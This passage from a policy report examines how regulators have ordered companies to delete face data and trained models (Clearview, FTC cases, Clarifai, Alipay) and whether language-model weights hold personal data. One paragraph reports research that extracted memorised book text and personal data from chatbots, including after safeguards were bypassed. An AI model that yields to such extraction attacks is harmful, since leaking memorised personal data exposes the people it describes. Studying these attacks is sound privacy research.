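| Strangers' photographs removed by mistake | about 70 million | about 44 billion |

Under the strict setting, the system has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of finding all ten photographs of one person, so nearly one person in ten could still be found. Comparing each person's template with the database's 70 billion photographs also produces about 70 wrong matches. For a million people, that is about 70 million wrong matches, or only 0.1% of the database. The loose setting protects people far better but deletes 63% of the database.

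The sums assume that errors are independent. In reality they cluster, so a company could delete every photograph of a woman who looks very like someone on the list, and miss every photograph of someone on the list whose pictures are all blurred. Marx's second set of results included eight pictures of other people. That is not an error rate, because the search ranks similar faces and does not decide who is who. But a company that deleted everything the search returned would have removed those eight pictures along with his.

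A loose match setting would delete some strangers by mistake, but few of them would mind. It would mainly harm Clearview and its customers, while a strict setting would harm people who were promised deletion and didn't get it. A regulator that leaves the setting to the company should expect a strict one, so it ought to specify in its order how many misses it will allow.

### Checking from outside

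Most of what regulators know about deletion at Clearview comes from the company itself. The Hamburg authority, for example, asked only to be notified of the deletion. A person can check by sending a new access request, which is roughly how Marx learned that Clearview still had his photograph, but the company runs that search and may not reply.

A better test would use a customer's account. A regulator could recruit volunteers known to be in the database before the deadline, then have a cooperating police force search for them afterwards. If 300 people chosen at random from those originally found no longer appeared, the regulator could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of that group could still be found. Clearview must not learn the names in advance, or it could delete just those 300. Repeating the searches a few months later would show whether the crawler had collected their photos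 again. European authorities would need help from a police force outside the EU, because Clearview says it has no customers there.

Clearview could pass the test perfectly by extending its Illinois filters, because a customer can't tell a blocked photograph from a deleted one. An auditor needs access to the servers to check that photographs were deleted. She could choose a sample herself from the identifiers that link each photograph to its metadata and template, then look for them in all three stores, in the backups and in any copies held by the contractors who run some of the scrapers. She should also check the separate collection that Clearview uses to train its recognition network. Ireland's regulator could audit Facebook at its Dublin base, but an auditor would need the company's consent or an American court order to audit Clearview.

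## Has any regulator made a company delete a model?

The orders against Clearview concern photographs and templates, and none appears to mention the recognition network. Clearview could delete every European photograph and template and still keep the network it would need to recognise the same people again. Regulators have required other companies to delete models. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, has done so since 2019, mostly through settlements, and South Korea's privacy commission ordered a deletion in January 2025. In most of these cases, nobody outside the company and the regulator knows whether the model was deleted.

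### An order against a bankrupt company

The FTC's first order of this kind was against Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that profiled American voters. Commissioner Phillips described its model in *Opinion of the Commission*. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge, ran a Facebook app that paid 250,000 to 270,000 Americans a few dollars each to answer survey questions, and collected their profile data. He used their answers and the public pages they had "liked" to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone. Facebook also let the app collect data about users' friends, some 50 to 65 million people, so he could score people who had never seen the survey. Despite a promise in the app not to download anything identifiable, it took each user's Facebook ID, which the FTC treated as deception.

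The FTC's *Final Order* of 25 November 2019 required Cambridge Analytica to destroy the Facebook data and any work product derived from it, "including any algorithms or equations". The company had ten days from the order's effective date to do so and thirty to confirm it in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It also had to list everyone who had received the data. The list was warranted because, according to Phillips, other people still held the data even after Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's British affiliate had certified that they had deleted it. Facebook had demanded that those involved delete the data after newspapers reported on the project in December 2015.

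The order is weak evidence that a regulator can win a contested case over a model. Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in May 2018 and never answered the complaint, so the FTC decided the case on undisputed facts. Kogan and the former chief executive, Alexander Nix, signed settlements that also required them to destroy the algorithms.

### What Everalbum had to delete

Everalbum, a San Francisco company that also traded as Paravision, ran a photo storage app called Ever. It told users that it would apply face recognition to their photos only if they turned the feature on. But according to *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021), by the American privacy advocacy group EPIC, the company gave that choice only to some users, including those in Illinois and Texas. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum deceived people about what happened to their photos after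 they deactivated their accounts. The company used customers' uploads to develop face recognition technology.

Everalbum settled in January 2021. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* treats photographs, templates and models separately. If a user has asked to close their account, the company must delete their photos and videos within 30 days. If a user still uses the app but never agreed to face recognition, the company can keep their photos but must delete the templates it computed from them, which the order calls "face embeddings", within 90 days. If a user expressly consented, the company can keep both their photos and their templates.

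These differences did not help the company keep its models. Within 90 days it also had to delete any "Affected Work Product", defined as models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from Ever's users. The definition has no exception for people who consented, and it counts ordinary pictures of faces as biometric information, which the GDPR does not. The company therefore had to delete a model if even one photo of a face from the app was in its training set.

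Under this wording, nobody has to work out how much a photo contributed to a model's weights, which is what makes removing one person's data so hard. It matters only whether the developer used the photo. Everalbum would also have to delete any copy of a covered model that it had tuned on other data, because Ever photos had still helped to develop it. Distillation is less clear. If engineers trained a new model only on the old one's outputs, Everalbum could have argued that it had used no biometric information from the app, although the FTC would surely have replied that it had done so indirectly. The order also does not expressly require Everalbum to recall software that customers already had.

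For each deletion, Everalbum had to send the FTC a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. If the law required it to keep something, such as evidence in a lawsuit, it had to explain what it kept and why, then delete it within 30 days after the legal duty ended. It also had to file a detailed compliance report after a year. The order lasts at least 20 years, and the FTC can demand records on ten days' notice, interview willing employees and pose as a customer. Each violation can bring civil penalties. But the order does not provide for an independent audit of the company's servers, so the main evidence that the models are gone is the company's sworn statements.

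Everalbum's oath is still a stronger assurance than anything European regulators have from Clearview, because Everalbum was an American company whose executives American prosecutors could charge with perjury.

FTC orders had previously made companies delete data but let them keep the resulting algorithms, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), a law firm note. Commissioner Rohit Chopra called the Everalbum terms an "important course correction", as Harvard's JOLT Digest reported. He contrasted them with Google's $170 million settlement over children's data and Facebook's $5 billion settlement, neither of which required the company to give up algorithms. The FTC reached the Facebook settlement in the same year that it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a bankrupt consultancy whose data had come from Facebook, to destroy its algorithms.

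### The orders that followed

In 2022 the FTC used nearly the same wording against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which offered a weight-loss programme to children as young as eight. The companies had collected children's information without their parents' permission, in breach of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. They agreed to pay $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Weight Management Companies Kurbo Inc. and WW International Inc*. They also had 90 days to delete every model developed even partly from that information and to swear they had done so, according to the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

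CyberScoop's *The FTC's biggest AI enforcement tool* covers two more settlements, both from 2023. One, with the education technology company Edmodo, concerned data about pupils as young as kindergarten age. The other required Ring, Amazon's security camera company, to delete algorithms and other products made from customers' videos that it had unlawfully reviewed. A separate settlement over the Alexa voice assistant required Amazon to delete voice recordings, locations and children's data, but CyberScoop did not count it as a model deletion case.

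In December 2023 the FTC reached a settlement with Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, over its use of face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The system had wrongly flagged innocent customers. Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance. It also had to delete the images and any algorithms made from them, and to tell outside companies that had received the images to do the same. Everalbum's order did not include this last requirement.

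| Company and year | Data at issue | What had to go besides the data | How the order came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | Facebook profiles | Algorithms and equations | FTC decision that the company did not oppose |
| Everalbum, 2021 | Photos from a storage app | Models developed even partly from them | Settlement |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Children's weight-loss data | Models developed even partly from it | Settlement that a court approved |
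| Edmodo, 2023 | Pupils' data | Models and algorithms | Settlement |
| Ring, 2023 | Videos from home cameras | Algorithms and other data products | Settlement |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Pictures of shoppers | Algorithms and other products | Settlement |

In 2024 the FTC also required Avast, a security software company that had sold its users' browsing histories, to delete the products and algorithms derived from them. None of these companies appears to have published its confirmation of deletion, and the FTC does not appear to have accused any of them of secretly keeping a model. They may all have complied, or nobody may have checked closely enough to find a copy, since a trained model is a file that an engineer can copy in minutes.

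The orders give companies a reason to keep better records. Ben Winters of EPIC told CyberScoop that a company that cannot trace which data went into which model should expect to delete an "overinclusive" set of data and models.

### What would happen if a company refused?

The FTC's main power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce" but does not mention models or deletion. The FTC argues that a company should not profit from breaking the law, and that the profit from a privacy violation may be a trained model. Rebecca Slaughter, then the acting chair, compared the Everalbum remedy with orders that make sellers give up the "ill-gotten monetary gains" of deceptive marketing.

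The comparison became awkward in April 2021, when the Supreme Court decided *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. It held that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, one of the laws the agency had relied on to recover such gains in court, allows injunctions but not the recovery of money. An order to delete a model is much closer to an injunction, so the decision doesn't rule it out. But a company could argue that the Court rejected the reasoning behind model deletion, and that destroying everything a model learned from lawful data amounts to a penalty.

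The FTC would have a good reply if it had imposed deletion through its own administrative procedure, as it did with Cambridge Analytica. Since the 1940s, the Supreme Court has let the agency choose its remedies as long as they reasonably relate to the unlawful practice. Deleting a model built from deceptively obtained photos seems to meet that standard, though this is less obvious if the photos were a tiny fraction of the training data.

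As of early December 2026, no judge appears to have decided whether regulators can force a company to delete a model. Everalbum gave up its right to judicial review as part of its settlement. A federal court approved the Kurbo order, but the government and the companies had requested it together in the Justice Department's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2022), so nobody argued against deletion. A company that settles avoids a long case and admits nothing, and it may value the model less than an outsider would expect.

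For scraped data, the FTC would first have to establish that the company broke American law. In two of the five cases that CyberScoop counted, it relied on the children's privacy law. It usually finds deception by comparing a company's conduct with its promises to users, but Clearview made no promise to the woman in the race photograph. The FTC would probably have to show unfairness instead, meaning a substantial injury that people could not reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition did not outweigh. When it alleged unfairness against Rite Aid, it could point to shoppers whom staff had followed or accused because of false matches. Injury is harder to prove for someone whose picture is only stored in a database.

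### Clarifai deletes its models without an order

The FTC's next big face recognition case ended very differently. In September 2014 the chief executive of Clarifai, an American AI company, wrote to a founder of the dating site OkCupid that the site "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data". OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. OkCupid gave Clarifai nearly three million users' photos, along with demographic and location information, according to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026). It set no limits on how Clarifai could use the data and received no payment. OkCupid's privacy policy did not allow this. When the New York Times uncovered the connection, the site denied having helped Clarifai. The FTC later had to go to court to obtain documents from OkCupid, PPC Land reported.

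On 30 March 2026 the FTC filed a settlement with OkCupid's operating company and its affiliate Match Group Americas. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) requires no deletion and imposes no fine. It forbids the companies to misrepresent how they handle personal data. It lasts 20 years from the day the court enters it, though the duties to create records and report corporate changes last 10. According to the FTC, both commissioners approved the order, and it becomes binding only when a judge signs it.

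Clarifai was not a party, so the order could not have bound it directly. Telling OkCupid to delete its own copies would not have affected Clarifai's models. The FTC could have required OkCupid to ask Clarifai to delete the photos and what it had built from them, much as Rite Aid had to contact outside companies, but the settlement does not require this.

Clarifai nonetheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted about three million photos, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, which draws on a document seen by Reuters. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the photos and had not shared the data with others. Trahan called this a step in the right direction but said the FTC "should have never settled for less in the first place".

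It is unclear whether the FTC had asked for the certificate. Knowingly lying to a federal agency is a crime, so the certificate gives some assurance, but Clarifai is not under an order and does not have to file further reports. It has not said how long it used the models. By the time it deleted them, it had held the photos for more than eleven years and could have trained several generations of better models. A commercial face recognition model from 2014 would have been worth very little in 2026, so Clarifai may have given up almost nothing. It is also hard to be sure that no later model was trained using an earlier one.

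On the day of the settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He said all options remained available but "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". Hughes and Whitford noted that a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy had not required deletion either, whereas such terms were common under Lina Khan, who chaired the agency until January 2025.

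Two settlements and a remark at a conference are not a formal change of policy. The law has not changed, and a later commission could return to the Everalbum wording. But the remedy has always depended on the FTC's willingness to ask for it, so a commission that considers it extreme can stop asking without announcing a change.

### South Korea's order to Alipay

South Korea has the clearest example of a regulator imposing deletion on an operating company without its agreement. Kakao Pay is a Korean payment app that people can use in Apple's App Store. Apple wanted to predict whether customers would have enough money to cover their purchases, so it had the payment company Alipay calculate a "non-sufficient funds" score for each Kakao Pay user. Apple used the score to decide whether to approve a payment and whether to bill purchases singly or in batches, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fintech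 Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*.

To help Alipay build the model, Kakao Pay sent it data on about 16 million users three times between April and July 2018, including account balances and the number of payments and top-ups over the previous seven days. From June 2019 to May 2024 it sent data every day, eventually covering 40 million people, and Alipay used this to calculate scores and update the model. Only iPhone users could have needed a score, and they were less than a fifth of the total. These details come from a statement by the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC, 2025), which found that users had never consented.

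On 22 January 2025 the commission fined Kakao Pay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) and Apple 2.4 billion won. It did not fine Alipay, but ordered it to destroy the scoring model to "address the root cause" of the violations. In the OkCupid case, the FTC had acted only against the company that supplied the photos. The Korean commission acted against both the supplier and the company that held the model, even though the latter was based in Singapore.

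Kakao Pay sued, but on 11 June 2026 the Seoul Administrative Court upheld the sanctions against it (Sung, 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*). The judges held that customers' consent to identity checks and billing did not cover sending their data abroad to calculate scores. Kakao Pay says it merely outsourced the calculation and sent the data in hashed form, meaning scrambled into codes. It has appealed (Kang, 2026, *Court Ruling Not Yet Finalized*).

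The lawsuit concerns Kakao Pay's penalties, and Alipay does not appear to have challenged the order against it. But the commission wanted the model destroyed because the transfers were unlawful. If the appeal court decides the transfers were ordinary outsourcing, that reason will mostly no longer apply, though Alipay may already have complied by then.

It is not known whether Alipay has complied. In December 2025 the commission announced that companies had carried out, or submitted plans for, 103 of the 108 orders and recommendations due in the first half of that year. Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025) names several companies that complied, but not Alipay. The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min nevertheless sees the order as a precedent. In IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*, Min contrasted it with the approach of European authorities,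 which had so far focused on the underlying data. The European authorities' power over models depends partly on whether a model itself counts as personal data.

### Meta keeps its network

Facebook's parent company, Meta, deleted users' face data but kept its face recognition model, which the FTC had not allowed Everalbum to do. In November 2021 Meta announced that it would stop recognising faces in Facebook users' photos and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. No regulator had ordered this, although the company had recently paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law. The New York Times reported at the time that Meta was keeping DeepFace, the network behind the system, and had not ruled out using face recognition in future products.

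The people whose templates Meta deleted benefited, because the site could no longer pick them out in a stranger's photo. But Meta kept the photos and the network, so it could have reversed the decision. Everalbum could also keep its active users' photos, but not the software trained on them. If the order had covered only templates, Everalbum could have kept that software, as Meta did.

The templates were data about individual people, and Meta needed them only for a feature it was closing. The network was a general tool that Meta could use elsewhere. When a company decides for itself what to delete, it will probably keep whatever has the most future value.

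### What the deleted models had in common

Each model that regulators have ordered a company to delete did one narrow job, and none was a foundation model. Cambridge Analytica's model predicted personality traits from Facebook likes, and Alipay's predicted whether somebody could pay. The training data usually came from a single source, such as an app or a set of cameras, so the company could tell fairly easily which models it had to delete. Nobody has published the models' sizes, but predicting a few traits from page likes takes a tiny fraction of the computing power a chatbot needs.

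Most of the companies could also keep operating without the deleted models. WW could sell weight-loss programmes and Ring could sell cameras while they trained new models on lawful data. Alipay's score was a small part of a large payments business. Everalbum had more to lose because it sold face recognition under the name Paravision. But its order allowed it to train a new model on the photos of users who gave express consent after a clear explanation.

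A foundation model has none of these features. Its developer has mixed text and pictures from millions of websites, other companies have built products on it, and training a replacement is extremely expensive. Under the wording Everalbum accepted, a single unlawfully copied race report in the training set would require deleting the whole model.

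## Does a model trained on personal data itself contain personal data?

The terms that Everalbum accepted depend only on whether its engineers used a photo from the app to develop a model. Article 58 of the GDPR instead lets an authority order the erasure of personal data. A company that trained a chatbot on the running club's race report has personal data in its archive and its training set, and an authority can order it to delete the data from both. If the model's weights also contain information about the runner, the same power covers the model. If they don't, the company can delete the documents and keep using the model.

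Other companies also have a stake in the answer. If weights contain personal data, buying or licensing a model carries the same duties as buying a large database about people, as Francis, Do and Gray explain in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?*

### Hamburg: the weights contain nobody's data

The Hamburg data protection authority, which had told Clearview to delete Matthias Marx's template, argued in July 2024 that language models store no personal data. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, distinguishes the model from the larger system, which also includes a user interface, filters and often a search function.

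The argument starts with how software cuts text into tokens, fragments that are usually shorter than a word. The name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training produces weights, numbers that express how likely one fragment is to follow another in a given context, and the name itself does not appear in them.

The authority then looked at what the EU's Court of Justice had counted as personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, which all point to a particular person or their property. The fragment "ller" doesn't point to anyone, and its tendency to follow "Mü" is a fact about the German language. The authority concluded that the weights contain no information relating to a person, so it doesn't matter what tools might be used to identify someone.

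Critics compare a model to an encrypted file, which is still personal data for whoever has the key. The authority replied that a key recovers the whole file, but no method can recover the whole training set from a model.

Models do sometimes repeat training text word for word, which counts against this view. The authority answered that a match can be a coincidence, and that deliberate extraction takes skill and access to the training data to check whether an output is real. Under the court's case law, a means of identification doesn't count if it is illegal or takes disproportionate effort, and the authority thought that extraction might be both. One research team spent only about $200 on queries, but the authority objected that this left out the researchers' time and the nine terabytes of text they used for checking.

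If the authority is right, the runner can demand erasure from a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not from its model. A company could also deploy a model that someone else trained unlawfully, because only the developer would have broken the law. Denmark's authority had taken a similar view in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

The weakest step in the argument that a model contains no personal data is the inference that the whole model identifies nobody because no single fragment does. A single letter in a text file identifies nobody either, yet the file can contain someone's medical history. The test should be whether the weights together let someone recover a statement about a person. The argument that recovering personal data takes too much effort is stronger, but it rests on facts that can change.

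### The EDPB: it depends on what someone can get out

In December 2024, the EDPB answered the same question at the Irish authority's request in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. It accepted that a model contains no ordinary records, but held that training can leave personal data "absorbed" in the weights. Information can relate to a person even in a form only a machine can read.

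A model designed to reveal personal data from its training, such as one tuned on a woman's recordings to imitate her voice, can never be anonymous. For other models, the EDPB set a test with two conditions. The likelihood that someone can extract personal data directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that a user obtains such data through queries, deliberately or by accident. Both conditions apply to every person in the training data, so a model that reveals one person's home address fails even if it reveals nothing about anyone else.

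The EDPB and the Hamburg authority agree that, in deciding whether a model is anonymous, only means of extracting personal data that are "reasonably likely to be used" count. They disagree about how far known extraction methods meet that standard, and about who has to show it. The EDPB expects a company that claims its model is anonymous to document that claim. A company that cannot do so may have breached the GDPR's accountability rule. Passing tests against known attacks is evidence only that the model resists those attacks, and a model open to the public needs tougher testing than one only employees can use.

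EDPB opinions do not bind courts, and the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on whether weights are personal data.

### How much models retain

Research since the Hamburg paper has made its view harder to defend. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download, had memorised 42% of the first Harry Potter novel well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. The model had memorised far less of most books. The figure for *Sandman Slim*, a lesser-known novel, was 0.13%.

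Filters on commercial chatbots don't always stop extraction. *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (Ahmed et al., 2026) reports recovering 76.8% of the same Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3, without needing to bypass any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of a book after its safeguards were bypassed, while GPT-4.1 produced only 4% before refusing to continue. Developers have since replaced all four models, and these results don't show how much the newest ones would reveal.

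Evidence that models memorise novels is a poor guide to whether they memorise private information, because popular novels appear on the web many times. The evidence on personal data comes from older experiments. In their $200 experiment, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found memorised personal information, such as phone numbers and email addresses, in about 17% of the ChatGPT outputs they examined. In *Legislative Update and Possible Authorization for CPPA's Positions on Pending Legislation*, a memo for California's privacy regulator, Mahoney (2024) cited an Indiana University experiment in which ChatGPT returned the names and email addresses of New York Times reporters.

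Another kind of leak reveals only that a document was in the training set. Hayes and colleagues (2025) found that even strong tests for this had limited success on language models. Given one document from the training set and one from outside it, the tests would correctly identify the training document less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A model has far too little room for its whole training set. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, estimated that models like GPT can store about 3.6 bits per weight. If that holds for a model with 70 billion weights, its capacity is

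70 billion × 3.6 bits ≈ 250 billion bits ≈ 30 gigabytes

Llama 3.1's training text was about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes. The model could hold about 30 gigabytes, or 0.05% of that, so the Hamburg authority was right that nobody can rebuild the training set from the weights. But 30 gigabytes is enough for a thousand characters about each of 30 million people, although a model uses much of its capacity for other things.

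*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model may itself legally be personal data if it has memorised some. On this evidence, large models trained on unfiltered web text have likely memorised some personal data, but are much less likely to have memorised data about any one obscure person. A race report that appears on a single page has probably left nothing that anyone could extract, but a local politician's address repeated on hundreds of pages may well be extractable.

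### If the training was unlawful

The EDPB wrote that when an authority finds that a developer broke the GDPR, it can order the developer to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the authority can order the erasure of the whole dataset, the model or both, provided that this is proportionate. The authority may consider whether the developer could fix the violation another way, such as by retraining. The EDPB distinguished three scenarios for what happens after training.

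A company that trained a model unlawfully may keep using it. If the weights contain personal data, an order to delete that data also prevents the company from using it later. Without an order, the later use isn't automatically unlawful. But if the company relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis, the authority should count the unlawful training against it in the balancing test, for instance because people would not expect their data to be used this way.

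If another company deploys the model, each company answers for its own processing. The deploying company should first check where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation, and should check in more detail where the risks are higher. The law firm Simmons & Simmons, in *Do LLMs actually store data?*, expects this to take considerable effort. If the developer has to erase data, it may also have to notify the companies using its model. The Hamburg authority would require none of this for the model itself.

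**The developer makes the model anonymous first.** If the company can prove that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the unlawful training does not affect later use. The GDPR applies separately to any personal data users type into the chatbot. Here the EDPB reaches the same result as Hamburg but requires proof for each model.

It is unclear whether an authority could order a company to delete an anonymous model. The EDPB wrote that authorities can still act against the original violation, and it listed erasing the model among the possible measures. But it also wrote that the violation should not affect how the company operates an anonymous model, and Article 58 refers to erasing "personal data". The company would therefore have a strong argument that authorities can order it to delete only its training data. If so, a developer that scrapes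 unlawfully but makes its model anonymous could keep the model, which Everalbum could not.

### How a developer is supposed to check

France's regulator, the CNIL, has turned the EDPB's test into a procedure in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026). Anyone who trains a model on personal data has to carry out and document this analysis.

The developer first looks for warning signs, such as names or facial photographs in the training data, rare records, and many copies of the same text. A model is also more likely to memorise data if it has many weights relative to the amount of training data, or if its developer did not use a technique such as differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the effect of any single record. The CNIL considers attack tests necessary for language models trained on unaltered web text, and recommends starting with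 the easiest attacks. If one of them extracts personal data, the developer can either stop and assume that everything in the training set is exposed, or continue testing to find out which types of data are.

A developer whose weights fail the test can still put the model inside a system that prevents direct access, filters outputs and logs suspicious use. If tests then show that the likelihood of extraction is insignificant, the use of that system may fall outside the GDPR, even though the model remains within it. Output suppression therefore has legal value for a company that offers its model only through a website, but it does little for a developer that publishes its weights, because anyone who downloads them can leave out the filters.

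A finding that a model is anonymous is also provisional. If someone later extracts personal data from it, the developer may have to report a data breach within 72 hours, and the CNIL may require the developer to retrain or withdraw the model.

### California's definition

A 2024 amendment to California's consumer privacy law states that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". It has been in force since 1 January 2025, according to EPIC's *California Legislative Session Roundup*. Mahoney thought the amendment merely restated existing law.

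An earlier draft named "the model weights of artificial neural networks". The final wording refers to systems instead, which Francis and colleagues noted leaves open whether the model itself contains personal information. The legislature's analysis suggested that a company could meet a deletion request by filtering outputs, removing the person from the training data, or adjusting the model to stop producing the information. Filtering has the same drawback as a block list of faces, because the company has to keep the information it blocks.

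The amendment also offers limited help with scraped data, because the state's privacy law does not treat "publicly available information" as personal information. The draft that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed would have excluded mass-scraped data from that exception, but Mahoney described the later changes to the exception as non-substantive. A Californian runner whose race report is on a public page may therefore have no right to have it deleted.

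### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend the GDPR and other digital laws. According to Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda*, the proposal says that personal data "may in some instances be retained" in a model. The package would make this retention easier to justify.

A new Article 88c would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI. Many already do, but this legal basis is disputed, as Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Daten-Omnibus*. A second change concerns sensitive data, such as information about health or political opinions, which Article 9 generally forbids companies to process. The text reproduced by CED (2026), a European dentists' association, would require developers to take measures to avoid collecting such data and to remove any they found. According to Morrison Foerster's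 *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, if removal would take disproportionate effort, they could keep the data as long as they prevented it from appearing in outputs or reaching others.

In the hardest cases, this would replace erasure of sensitive data with output suppression. Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that an early 2026 draft from the Council, which represents member states' governments, gave "re-engineering the AI system or model" as an example of disproportionate effort. Removing data from a foundation model's weights nearly always requires such re-engineering, so the exception could cover most sensitive data that ends up in the weights.

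In April 2026 a Council draft rejected the main provision, Article 88c, as Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported. On 21 October the Council agreed on a position that restores it as Article 88bis. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the overall position, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The privacy group noyb objected in *EU Member States approve "digital expropriation" of Europeans for AI companies* (2026) that AI companies' commercial interests would generally override people's rights, and that the safeguards the Council mentioned already apply. People would keep the right to object to the use of their data.

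The Council rejected the narrower definition of personal data that the Commission had wanted (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). That definition might have let a company that deploys someone else's model argue that the weights are not personal data in its hands.

None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. If Article 88bis survives, it will leave open whether weights are personal data, but the question would come up less often because authorities would find fewer cases of unlawful training to correct.

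### A face recognition network

Face templates are clearly personal data because each one exists to single out one person. The Hamburg authority found no such link to a person in fragments of words.

The network that computes the templates is harder to classify. The Hamburg authority limited its argument to language models, but by the same reasoning, the weights would count as general patterns in human faces. Under the EDPB's test, the answer depends on how the company trained the network and what it kept.

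In one common training method, engineers add a temporary final layer that has a list of numbers, *W*ⱼ, for each person *j* in the training set. The network turns a photo into a template *x* and estimates the probability that it shows person *j*:

*p*ⱼ = exp(*s* · cos(*W*ⱼ, *x*)) / Σₖ exp(*s* · cos(*W*ₖ, *x*))

Here cos is the similarity measure that a face search uses, *s* is a fixed scaling number, and the sum runs over everyone in the training set. Training pulls each *W*ⱼ towards the templates of person *j*, so it becomes a kind of average template of that person's face. A company that kept this layer would have a biometric database inside its model. Developers usually discard the layer because it can recognise only the people in the training set. It is not publicly known whether Clearview used this method or kept such a layer.

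Without that layer, the network is much closer to anonymous. The face-reconstruction studies the EDPB cited attacked networks that could still identify the people in their training data. Someone with other photographs of the runner might still work out that she was in the training set, for example if the network grouped her pictures unusually tightly. The CNIL lists facial photographs as a warning sign and includes this kind of inference among the attacks to test for, so Clearview would have to run tests before it could call the network anonymous.

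If the network passed, the GDPR would still apply whenever Clearview used it on someone the law protects. Computing a template for a woman in France is new processing of her biometric data and needs its own lawful basis. The CNIL could forbid that, and could order Clearview to delete the training photographs of people in France, but it would probably have to leave the network alone. The Omnibus would probably not make the templates lawful, because its exception for sensitive data is meant for developers who try to avoid collecting such data, and Clearview produces templates on purpose.

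## What have regulators required of foundation model developers?

The EDPB considers that an authority can order a developer to erase an unlawfully trained model if that is proportionate. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have ordered this for a foundation model. The closest case was in May 2026, when four Canadian regulators recommended that OpenAI "untrain" two models or show why it could not. Elsewhere, authorities have mostly required developers to pause and offer people an opt-out before resuming.

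### Italy blocks ChatGPT and loses its case

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Italian data protection authority temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. It cited the fault and doubts about whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for training. OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy and began talks with the authority. Within two weeks the authority offered to suspend the ban if OpenAI met certain conditions, such as giving people a way to object to training on their data. ChatGPT returned at the end of April, and the authority had not asked OpenAI to alter the models behind it.

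In November 2024 Italy's privacy watchdog fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign in Italian media, but did not order it to delete any data or model. The watchdog had found that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data "without having an adequate legal basis", according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

A Rome court annulled the fine and the campaign on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether the training was lawful. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company answers for cross-border processing to the authority of the country where it has its main European office. OpenAI had no such office when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so any national authority could act. It set up an Irish subsidiary four days after the fault, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised this as its European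 base in February 2024. The court held that a case moves to the new lead authority unless the old one has already reached a final decision, PPC Land reported, and Italy's decision came nine months after the DPC's recognition.

The Italian authority argued that the rule should not cover violations that ended before the Irish company took charge. The judge replied that a court would then have to examine the violations before it knew which authority could investigate them. That is a fair point about procedure, but it means a company under investigation can change its regulator by opening an office. Other European authorities had already sent their OpenAI files to the Irish regulator, the DPC, which does not appear to have announced a decision on how OpenAI trained its models.

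### Promises to the Irish regulator

The DPC also leads on Meta, Google and X (formerly Twitter). Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), which covers its supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, describes a process based on engagement and recommendations. However, the DPC first took X to court. Between 7 May and 1 August 2024, X processed Europeans' public posts to train Grok, its family of AI models. The DPC made an urgent application to the Irish High Court, and X agreed to suspend the processing, according to *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

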